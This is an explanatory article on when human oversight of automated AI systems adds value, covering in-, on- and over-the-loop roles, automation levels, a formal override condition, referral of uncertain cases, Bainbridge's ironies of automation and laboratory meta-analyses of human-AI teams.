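# When human oversight of automated AI systems remains useful, including remote supervision of dangerous work

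## What it means to keep a human involved

Human oversight of an automated system means assigning people to monitor it and giving them the ability to intervene, with the aim of reducing harm. The practice is older than artificial intelligence (AI). Pilots watch autopilots, and plant operators watch control panels. It now extends to hospitals, robotaxi control rooms and welfare offices, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. It is usually called having "a human in the loop", a phrase that covers jobs with little in common.

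A radiologist opens a head scan on which software has already marked a suspect region and given a probability of bleeding, but she reads the image herself before she writes a diagnosis. A driverless taxi stops behind a delivery van and sends a query to a worker in a distant office about whether it may cross the centre line to get past. The worker checks the camera feed and approves, and the car does its own steering. A woman applies for a benefit and software rejects her claim, and no official looks at her file before the letter goes out.

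The radiologist makes the decision, the remote worker supplies one missing judgement, and in the benefits case nobody takes part in individual decisions. The agency could still claim some human involvement, because officials wrote the eligibility rules and somebody reads the monthly totals.

### In, on and over the loop

A human is in the loop when a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. A human is on the loop when the system acts on its own while a person watches and can step in. A human is over the loop when a person sets the system's goals and limits and reviews its results in aggregate, as an official checking monthly totals does.

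A human in the loop and a human on the loop differ in what happens if the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls the first a gate and the second a switch. At a gate, the process halts until the person contributes. With a switch, it runs by default, and the person can only stop or redirect it. A mandatory signature is therefore a gate even if the signer never reads the page, because being in the loop depends on how the process is set up, not on how much scrutiny anyone applies.

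Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop depends on the decision. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs its occupant's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the occupant objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The same occupant is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. For braking, the occupant can at most adjust the trigger settings beforehand.

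Baum and Laux have no separate category for the human over the loop. They count reviewing logs afterwards and setting limits in advance as two more ways of being on the loop. A separate term is still useful because, as they say themselves, what matters is whether a person can act before the individual decision takes effect. An office that holds a week's decisions for review on Friday can still stop each one. If it only reads last month's totals, it can change next month's decisions but not the one already made about the woman with the rejection letter.

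Other sources use these terms loosely. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), drawing on European Union terms from 2019, adds a "human in command" who holds ultimate authority. It also ties the on-the-loop role to low-risk systems, which defines the role by the stakes rather than by who acts first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the older phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation the human prevented unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorised consequential actions, and in machine learning the human supplied feedback for training.

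*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues against using the "in the loop" metaphor for decision systems. The paper says that a robot has a real loop, in which information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the motors, but that a benefit decision has no such return path. It adds that a colleague who is "kept in the loop" is told what is happening but need not act. The title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to talk of human involvement that makes a system look safe without disclosing what the human does. The criticism is fair when a vendor leaves the person's job unspecified, but it is much weaker once the person's power over each decision is spelled out.

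### Degrees of automation

Engineers needed finer distinctions long before the current systems existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which dealt with remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms, set out a scale of ten levels for dividing a decision between person and computer. For the head scan, where the decision is whether to page the surgical team, the levels are roughly as follows.

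| Level | What the software does | What is left to the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Reads the scan, decides and pages |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Follows the recommendation or ignores it |
| 5 | Pages the team if she approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Pages the team after, say, two minutes unless she objects | Has two minutes to veto |
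| 7 | Pages the team, then always informs her | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Pages the team, informs her on request | Learns of it if she asks |
| 9 | Pages the team, informs her if its own rules call for it | Learns of it if the software reports it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to her | Nothing |

Baum and Laux observe that between levels 5 and 6, the human goes from having to approve an action to being able to stop it. If a radiologist is distracted, no page goes out at level 5, but one does at level 6.

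A single level of automation per system is too coarse, though, because a machine may do all of one part of a job and hardly any of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. For the head scan, automation is high in gathering and analysis and low in deciding and acting. The robotaxi is highly automated in all four, with a human helping on one decision it cannot settle. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it, so the remaining job is rarely just the old one with fewer tasks.

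Some researchers reject such scales, arguing that they lack scientific grounding, fix the division of labour in advance, and treat people and machines as interchangeable parts. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) records these objections and a reply by the human-factors researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who argue that the levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and can change during use. The operator changes the level in *adaptable* automation, while the system changes it in *adaptive* automation, as when a US Air Force fighter's collision-avoidance system takes the controls because the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

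### What counts as oversight

Human oversight requires more than giving a person a place in the process. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. This working definition grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. Under it, one or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe.

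In this definition, "deliberate" means that somebody assigned the person the role and trained them for it, so a claimant who spots an error in her own rejection letter is not providing oversight. Because oversight is measured by harm, a count of completed reviews does not by itself show that it is working.

Gaube and colleagues describe at least three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, a person halts or corrects a single output, as when a radiologist overrides the score on one patient's scan. (An override is a person's decision to reject or change what the system proposed or did.) In the systemic layer, developers or safety officers watch for patterns such as drift, a change in the system's performance over time, and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce legal and contractual duties, for example by using patient reports to order retraining. The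 benefits office might have effective systemic and compliance layers but no real-time layer.

Human oversight can have three aims. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of what it can do. Even this requires situation awareness, which is an understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Error detection is harder because the system gives no sign that anything is wrong, so the person must notice the bad output and decide whether to override it. The most ambitious aim is synergy, in which a human and an AI together perform better than either would alone.

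People often confuse synergy with augmentation, where a human with AI performs better than the human alone. Suppose a radiologist working alone catches 80 of 100 bleeds, the software alone catches 90, and the two together catch 87. The software has augmented the radiologist, but there is no synergy because the two together catch fewer bleeds than the software alone. A hospital that cared only about missed bleeds would do better to use the software without the radiologist.

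Gaube and colleagues also name preconditions. To monitor, the overseer must have relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is still feasible. A remote worker whose video feed has frozen lacks the information needed to monitor, and a clerk who sees a mistake but has no permission to reopen the file lacks the authority to intervene.

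The person's judgement must also be partly their own. Baum and Laux contrast a radiologist who reviews a flagged mammogram alongside the patient's history with a surgeon who sees the tissue through a computer-generated overlay. The surgeon could not form the same judgement without the machine. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) concludes that such dependence erodes the ability to assess the system. This dependence differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, because a surgeon may check carefully and still have only the overlay to check against.

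### Trust, distance and replacement

Trust is an attitude or belief about how dependable a system is, while reliance is what a person does with its advice. A clinician may distrust a tool and still follow it because the queue is long. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* lists trust as one influence on the use of automation, along with mental workload and risk, and uses "misuse" only for over-reliance. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and a questionnaire about trust cannot measure this.

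Remote supervision is the general term for watching, guiding or controlling a machine from afar, and its forms are easily confused. In remote driving, also called teleoperation, a person directly controls the machine's movement, as when someone guides a robot arm by joystick. In remote assistance, the person answers questions or gives guidance while the machine keeps control of its movement. The robotaxi worker did this, and so does someone who tells a robot arm to take the nut off a bolt and then watches.

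Latency, the delay between an event at the machine and its appearance to the operator, or between a command and its effect, matters more for remote driving than for remote assistance. A one-second delay can make a remotely driven car crash, but it usually just adds a second to the wait when a stationary car needs an answer. The two roles also differ in fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise adequately. A remote driver can handle only one vehicle. An assistant can serve several, provided they do not all need help at once, and may spend long stretches with nothing to do. The US National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with very high responsibility and very little work, a combination that wears down attention.

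When a tool helps a worker, someone still performs or checks the task. In full replacement, the tool does the whole task and no worker checks individual cases. The benefits software is a full replacement by this standard, even if the agency dismissed no one. Deskilling is a slower change that falls between the two, in which people lose the ability to do a task after a machine has been doing it. An office may keep its reviewers and find years later that they can no longer do the work they are supposed to review.

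### Reasons for keeping a person

Arguments for human involvement often fail to distinguish between several purposes. One is accuracy, since the person may catch errors or have information the system lacks. Another is physical safety. A supervisor may protect people near the machine, and remote operation protects the supervisor by keeping them out of the mine or radioactive cell.

A system that is accurate on average can still treat people unfairly. It may have what the law calls a disparate impact, meaning that it appears neutral but disadvantages a protected group. A claimant may also want a hearing from someone who can consider what the form left out, whatever the system's error rate.

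Accountability requires a person who can explain a decision, reverse it and answer for it. Adding a person in name only can defeat this purpose. *AI and Human Oversight* relays a warning about the "moral crumple zone", in which clinicians and patients take the blame for failures that began inside an opaque system. The last reason to keep a human involved is that people need paid work, and some would keep a human in a job for that reason alone.

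Evidence for one of these purposes is not evidence for another. If a trial found that reviewers added nothing to accuracy, that would not change the case for an appeal officer. A mine that moves its drivers to a control room in the city may have made them safer, but that does not show how many of them will keep their jobs. Similarly, a worker's need for a wage does not show that the worker's checks catch errors.

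### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can identify the conditions under which a person could improve an outcome, and can sometimes prove that no improvement is possible unless those conditions hold. How often real workplaces meet them has to be measured. Laboratory experiments come closest to isolating causes, because the researcher knows the right answers and can randomly assign participants to different arrangements. They are less realistic, though, because participants may be novices with little at stake, and the machine may make errors far more often than it would at work.

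Field trials run the same comparison with real staff and real patients or claimants, though a result from one hospital or court may depend on local habits. Operating records cover far more hours than any trial, but they usually lack a comparison group, and the operator often chooses what to count. For example, a log of human interventions omits the moments when somebody should have intervened and did not. Software usage logs have the same gap, since they record a click on "approve" the same way whether or not the person read the screen.

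Official inquiries, crash investigations and court cases can reconstruct a single failure in detail, including who had the power to stop it and what they knew. They cannot show how often systems fail, because they only examine cases that went wrong or led to a dispute. Labour-market data can show whether employment or pay fell in occupations exposed to AI, but separating the effect of a tool from that of interest rates or a hiring slump requires further assumptions. Surveys record which decisions people say they want humans to make. This is evidence about whether the public will accept a system, but not about whether humans would make better decisions.

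## Theory: the conditions under which a person adds value

A reviewer can improve an AI system's results by correcting wrong outputs, or make them worse by rejecting right ones. Whether review helps on balance depends on how often she does each and on how many outputs are wrong.

### The override condition

Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right. Let *c* be the probability that the reviewer accepts an output when it is right, and *d* the probability that she corrects it when it is wrong. The final decision is right if the AI was right and she accepted, or if the AI was wrong and she corrected it, so the two together have an accuracy of

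a·c + (1 − a)·d

Without her, accuracy is simply *a*. Review therefore raises accuracy only if

(1 − a)·d > a·(1 − c)

The left side is the share of all cases in which she corrects a wrong answer, and the right side is the share in which she replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Only overrides that end in the right answer count towards *d*, because with more than two options she may replace one wrong answer with another.

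Suppose a reviewer accepts 95 percent of an AI's right outputs and corrects 40 percent of its wrong ones. She improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 88.9 percent of the time. If the AI is right 70 percent of the time, she repairs 12 percent of all cases and spoils 3.5 percent, so accuracy rises to 78.5 percent. If it is right 90 percent of the time, she repairs 4 percent and spoils 4.5 percent, so accuracy falls to 89.5 percent. Her skill is the same in both cases, but the more accurate AI leaves her fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil.

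The same condition can be written as d/(1 − c) > a/(1 − a). The left side is how many times as likely the reviewer is to reject a wrong output as a right one, and the right side is the odds that the AI is right. This reviewer's ratio is 8, which is more than enough when the odds are 7 to 3, slightly too low when they are 9 to 1, and far too low when they are 99 to 1. A reviewer who overrides at random has a ratio of 1, so they help only if the AI is wrong more than half the time.

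A reviewer can add value even if they are less accurate than the AI when working alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for checking requirements in default judgments, which are rulings against a party who never responded to a lawsuit. Unassisted people did worse than the tool on every requirement. People using the tool caught most of its mistakes and did better than the tool alone on most requirements.

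Some reviewers correct too few of the AI's errors to make up for the correct recommendations they reject. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), the AI's recommendations were right 66.7 percent of the time on average. When a recommendation came with a predicted outcome, participants followed 83.8 percent of the correct ones and overrode 29.1 percent of the incorrect ones. Those rates imply that participants were right about 65.6 percent of the time, slightly less often than if they had followed the AI every time.

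### When some errors cost more

Accuracy counts every error equally, which is often the wrong way to count. Suppose software clears head scans as free of bleeding and a radiologist rereads each cleared scan. When she corrects a wrong clearance, the hospital avoids a missed bleed, which would have cost *K*. When she rejects a right clearance, it pays *k* for a false alarm. Leaving aside the cost of her time, review is now worthwhile if

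(1 − a)·d·K > a·(1 − c)·k

If ten of 1,000 cleared scans hide a bleed, the same reviewer finds four of them and raises about 50 false alarms. Accuracy drops from 99 percent to about 94.5 percent, yet the hospital should keep her if a missed bleed is more than about 12 times as harmful as a false alarm. The table repeats the calculation for other systems, with *c* at 0.95 and *d* at 0.4 throughout.

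| Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy with the reviewer | K must exceed k by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.785 | 0.3 |
| 0.90 | 0.895 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.945 | 12 |
| 0.999 | 0.949 | 125 |

This reasoning is easy to abuse, because any reviewer looks worthwhile if *K* is large enough. It holds only if the reviewer can catch catastrophic errors in particular, and her record on ordinary mistakes is weak evidence that she can. If a catastrophic error occurs once in 10,000 cases, an office has to go through about 100,000 cases to see ten. Wrongful overrides must also do little harm, which is usually true of holding a payment for a day but not of shutting down an aircraft's engines in flight.

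Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, also put preventing harm ahead of average performance. They sort human roles by what the person can do to the computation. In "trivial monitoring" the person can only stop it. In an "endpoint action" the machine hands over once and the person finishes the decision, while in "involved interaction" work passes back and forth. They favour involved interaction for safety because it gives the person more chances to catch a problem, though it makes the outcome harder to predict. Their model treats the person as an "oracle", a term from computability theory for a component whose answers the machine takes as given. The model can therefore describe how much influence a person has, but whether that influence helps depends on *c* and *d*.

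### Referring only some cases

A person who reviews every case has many chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one. With selective referral, or "learning to defer", the system instead decides most cases itself and refers only those where the person's expected error is lower than its own.

Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and can sort the 1,000 into a group of 800, of which it gets 780 right, and a group of 200, of which it gets 120 right. If the reviewer from the earlier example sees only the group of 200, she raises the number right in it from 120 to 146. Because she reviews only cases where *a* is low, the total rises to 926, compared with 900 for the system alone and 895 if she reviews everything.

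Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the rule for dividing cases between a classifier and a human expert. A second component, the "rejector", decides which of them handles each case. To minimise errors, it should refer a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best answer. If the classifier is only 60 percent likely to be right but the expert is 55 percent likely, the classifier should keep the case. Older methods with a fixed confidence threshold use only the classifier's confidence and ignore how accurate the expert would be.

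The person's time is limited too. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) treats referral as a way to allocate a fixed amount of human effort, and tests the approach on photographs used to diagnose diabetic eye disease. Doctors had an error rate of roughly 5.5 percent and the algorithm 4 percent. Dividing the cases between them lowered the rate to about 3.5 percent. The algorithm made no errors on some 40 percent of the images, so several doctors could look at each of the harder ones. The paper's method also lets a planner weight machine errors more heavily than human ones, but even a heavy weight leaves the error-free cases with the machine.

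Referring uncertain cases to a person works only if the system's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. Errors made with high confidence never reach a person. The usual requirement is calibration, meaning that of all the cases to which a system assigns a 90 percent probability, 90 percent turn out as predicted. Calibration is necessary but not sufficient. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers yes-or-no decisions in which the person and the machine are both perfectly calibrated. It proves that any fixed rule for combining their probabilities will, in some settings, do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless the rule essentially always follows the same one.

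A rule that follows whichever is more confident, the person or the machine, can be right less often than either alone. Suppose a radiologist reads a batch of 100 scans, is 80 percent sure that each shows a bleed, and is right on 80. The software reports 90 percent confidence in a bleed on 80 of the scans and is right on 72 of them. On the other 20 it reports 60 percent confidence that there is no bleed and is right on 12. The rule follows the radiologist on those 20, so it gets 80 of the 100 scans right, while the software alone gets 84. In a second batch the roles are reversed, and the rule again gets 80 right while the radiologist alone gets 84. Over both batches, the radiologist and the software are each right on 164 scans and the rule on only 160. The radiologist's 80 percent confidence matched her accuracy across the whole first batch, but she was right on only 8 of the 20 scans where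 the software's answer differed from hers.

Peng and colleagues identify two ways around their theorem. The first is for the two sets of predictions to be independent, which nobody can guarantee for a person and a machine. The second is to have data on how the two err jointly, which is why learning to defer needs records of the expert's past decisions alongside the correct answers. The theorem also allows one safe exception, in which a second party overrides the first only when it is certain. A reviewer whose job is to catch obvious blunders fits this description if her certainty is justified.

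Referral also fails if the person tends to make the same mistakes as the machine. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared human and AI choices across ten datasets in which the AI was right 77 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who had decided independently tended to make the same choice. Showing people the machine's answer can add to the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. When participants saw the model's two leading answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a gain that could easily have been chance.

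Evidence from child protection supports the other side. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied hotline staff who used a risk score to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was an incorrect estimate of risk, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. They evidently had some other basis for judging the risk, which Mozannar and Sontag call side information. This is a reason to expect a person's errors to differ from the machine's.

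### The time condition

A reviewer with excellent judgement is still useless if she is too late. She has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the action has to take effect. The time condition is that

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm)

where t(harm) runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the point at which nobody can prevent the damage. For a remote operator, transmission delay adds to the left side.

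*Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) puts the lag between a human decision and the muscles' response at about half a second. A car at 108 kilometres an hour covers 15 metres in that time, and the driver also needs time to notice the hazard and think. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) describes a case with more time. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had 30 minutes to assess a warning of nuclear attack, which he judged to be a false alarm. The essay contrasts this with modern systems that decide in milliseconds, but the scope for human intervention depends on how soon a decision causes harm, not on how quickly it is made. Software can reject a benefit claim in a millisecond and still leave a person a month to reverse the decision before the claimant misses a payment.

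In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that failures which develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. When failures develop more slowly, operators can gain time through responses they have practised until they are automatic. Manual shutdown is reasonable where the process can run for several minutes while somebody works out what is happening.

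When a person must approve each action beforehand, the relevant harm is that caused by waiting. Delaying a payment may do trivial harm, but a patient with a brain bleed gets worse while the request sits unread.

### Bainbridge's ironies and the limits of attention

So far *c* and *d* have been fixed numbers, but Bainbridge argued that automation itself lowers them. She started with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to eliminate the role. The designer's own errors then become a major source of trouble, and the operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, often an arbitrary collection with little support.

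Automation leaves operators two kinds of work, monitoring and taking over. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may have lost them. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual, and they lack current knowledge of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, whereas a person called in by an alarm has to act on very little information. She worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

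Monitoring is difficult for a different reason. Plant managers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more variables, faster and by more exact criteria, nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" when human judgement was inadequate to begin with.

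Attention also limits how much a person can add. Bainbridge, citing experiments by Norman Mackworth, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Cummings gives 20 to 30 minutes. If *d* falls from 0.4 to 0.2 over a shift while *c* stays at 0.95, the AI accuracy above which review makes results worse drops from 0.889 to 0.8. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

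These findings apply most directly to a person monitoring a display on which little happens. A caseworker who opens and decides each file is more actively involved, and Bainbridge observed that manual operators notice abnormal readings in the variables they use for their work. She suggested giving operators a period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. She also wanted systems to fail obviously, because an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. Systems that hardly ever need a person may need the most spending on operator training.

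Bainbridge supports her paper's argument with other people's studies and reports no measurements of her own. The argument depends on the operator being the fallback. She recommended automatic shutdown where software can stop the process safely at low cost, and most of the ironies about takeover then disappear.

### Uncertainty and expertise

Cummings offers a way to predict which tasks will still need people, based on the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is practised and nearly automatic, such as holding an aircraft at a steady height. Rule-based behaviour follows a procedure, as when a pilot sees an engine light and looks up the checklist. Knowledge-based behaviour uses a mental model to form a plan in an unfamiliar situation. Cummings adds a fourth level, expertise, which is judgement people acquire by handling very different conditions.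 She then compares people and computers at each level as uncertainty varies. Computers have the greatest advantage in skill-based tasks with low uncertainty, and people have the greatest advantage in tasks that require expertise under high uncertainty.

Her example of knowledge-based behaviour is the airliner that lost both engines over New York in 2009. The captain judged that he could not reach an airport and chose to land on the Hudson River, while the flight computer trimmed the aircraft and calculated the best gliding speed. Skills are well suited to automation only if the sensors are reliable. Rules are harder to automate because somebody must first recognise which rule applies, and an optimising program uses only the variables its designers thought to include.

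One problem with the scheme is that if machines do all the routine work, it is hard to see where the next experts will come from. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Cummings predicted that automation would keep pushing people up the scale towards expertise. But she had earlier written that a pilot who has dealt with many failures is more of an expert than one who has flown the same thousands of hours without trouble. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the crew had not built up the knowledge to cope.

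Uncertainty alone is also a poor guide to where a person helps. Some cases are uncertain for everybody, and referring them to an expert only adds delay. A person helps when they are less likely than the machine to make an error on that case, as in Mozannar and Sontag's rule, and the difference between their error rates changes as machines improve. Cummings's diagram is therefore best read as showing where people had the advantage in 2014.

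### Better systems and longer queues

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) estimates how far that advantage can shrink. Online participants saw an assessment from OpenAI's GPT-4o and judged whether factual statements were true. When the AI was confident, people did worse than if they had followed it, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. The best policy left cases to the AI when it was confident and gave people the rest. It reached 74.9 percent accuracy, 1.6 percentage points above full automation. Showing people the AI's assessment in the cases they were given added almost nothing.

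The economists then recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with access to web search.

| Predicted result | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides every case | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide every case with the AI's assessment | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases referred to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, putting a person in charge of every decision lowers accuracy by more than three points, and careful referral raises it by only 0.3. These figures are predictions that assume people would respond to a given level of AI confidence just as they did in the original experiment. The GPT-4o column also shows higher accuracy for people than the follow-up test, where participants deciding every case with the AI's help reached only 72.3 percent. The participants were amateurs checking neutral statements,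 without the private knowledge a caseworker might have. Still, the effects are in the direction the override condition predicts.

Better systems may also change how the reviewer works. Agarwal and colleagues found that people shown the AI's assessment put in 9 to 11 percent less effort, measured by time spent and use of outside sources, with the largest drops where the AI was confident. The effect on the quality of their judgement was small in this experiment. Still, the drop in effort means that nobody can measure *c* and *d* with one model and assume they will hold for the next.

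A high volume of cases can also prevent a reviewer from adding value. A person who must approve 2,000 cases in an eight-hour shift has 14.4 seconds for each, with no breaks. If the system is right 99 percent of the time, 20 of those cases are wrong. At the rates used above, which are generous for a 14-second review, she corrects eight of the errors and changes 99 correct decisions to wrong ones.

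At that scale, checking a random sample may be a better use of the officer's time than reviewing every case. The override condition treats each case separately, but the same software fault can affect many cases. Suppose a faulty rule affects 3 percent of 10,000 benefit decisions, and an officer examines 100 of them at random, with time to read each file. If she recognises the fault in 40 percent of the affected files she examines, she has about a 70 percent chance of catching it at least once. The agency can then correct the rule and reopen all 300 affected cases. Gaube and colleagues describe this as the systemic layer of oversight, and it can work where case-by-case approval has become a formality. It does very little to catch one-off errors, since a sample of 100 will miss about 99 percent of them.

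## Laboratory experiments: do people and AI decide better together?

An experiment can test for synergy only if it scores the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task. Many experiments leave out the AI alone, so they can show augmentation but not synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected experiments that reported all three scores. They kept 74 papers from 5,126 search results. These papers were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and described 106 experiments. Many of the experiments had several conditions or measures, so together they yielded 370 comparisons, or effect sizes.

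The researchers converted each result to Hedges' g so that they could pool measures as different as diagnostic accuracy and forecasting error. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a gain of about five points. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

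On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone, with a g of −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74).

Matching the better of the human and the AI is a demanding standard, because an organisation can only do it by knowing in advance which of them is better. Combinations of people and AI outperformed the AI alone by 0.30 on average, but the interval, from −0.03 to 0.62, includes zero. An office that handed every task to the AI without testing it first would not clearly have done better than one that kept people involved. Results also varied widely. Of 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks, 140 favoured the combination over the better of the human and the AI.

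### Which combinations gained

Vaccaro and colleagues then looked for moderators, features of an experiment that go with better or worse results.

| Comparisons | Number | Against the better of the two (95% interval) | Against people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | +0.64 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | +0.52 |
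| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | +0.74 |
| Human stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | +0.40 |

Participants in decision tasks chose among set options or gave a number, while those in creation tasks produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain for creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between that gain and the loss for decision tasks probably is not (p = 0.006). The researchers suggest that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts an AI can fill in.

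MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the paper, lists summarising social media posts among the tasks where combinations often beat both people and AI. But in one summarising experiment in the data, people who edited an AI's summary of a post produced summaries that scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for people working alone and 4.7 for the AI alone. The advantage for creative work is based on only 34 comparisons, so more experiments are needed before using it to decide how to assign work.

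The relative strength of the human and the AI mattered more. In an interview for MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggested that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. A simpler possible explanation is that the human made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems. A person who is more accurate than the AI can ignore its advice without becoming less accurate, but one who is less accurate has to defer to it most of the time just to match it. The override condition leads to the same expectation, since a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct. The pooled data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

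Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference. Combinations of people and AI averaged −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. Displaying the AI's confidence did not reliably help either, and the average was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts.

### Fake reviews and bird photographs

The paper's main examples of a loss and a gain come from a single study, *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). The researchers gave online workers 30 items to label, with about 25 people in each group. One group worked without AI. A second saw predictions from an AI described as 90 percent accurate. A third saw the same predictions, plus a warning about the types of item where the AI did badly. The researchers had staged the predictions to be right for 19 of the 20 ordinary items but only three of the ten difficult ones,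 so the overall accuracy was 73 percent.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The combined scores appear to come from the third group, which had the warnings. In the bird task, participants who saw only the predictions did worse on woodpeckers than participants with no AI, and adding the warning restored accuracy. The overall gain over unaided participants was only just significant (p = 0.048).

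In the review task, the warnings made no significant difference on the items they covered. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. But a review is either genuine or fake, so anyone who learns that the AI is right 20 percent of the time on a certain type can choose the opposite answer. Following the AI on ordinary reviews and reversing its answer on the difficult types would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87 percent, without any skill at judging reviews. Participants scored below that, even though the information they needed to beat the AI was on the screen.

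The stronger partner does not always gain, either. In the study's third task, classifying satellite images, people alone scored about 90 percent and the AI again scored 73 percent. Neither form of help significantly changed people's overall accuracy.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2024 average is too pessimistic because people who never find out which answers were right have little basis for deciding when to trust the AI. For their reanalysis, first released in December 2025, they checked whether participants in all 74 papers had practice, repeated sessions or outcome feedback (learning the correct answer after making a decision). The typical study had one session, no practice and no feedback, with a median of 30 trials. Only ten of the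 74 gave outcome feedback.

Compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, combinations with feedback averaged +0.12 and those without it averaged −0.17. The evidence for this difference was tentative, but it was stronger where the AI also explained its output. Combinations with explanations but no feedback showed a clear loss (−0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). Those with both showed a gain of 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48 and there were only 24 such comparisons. Where the AI gave no explanation, feedback made no detectable difference. One reading is that explanations help only if people can learn whether convincing ones usually come with right answers.

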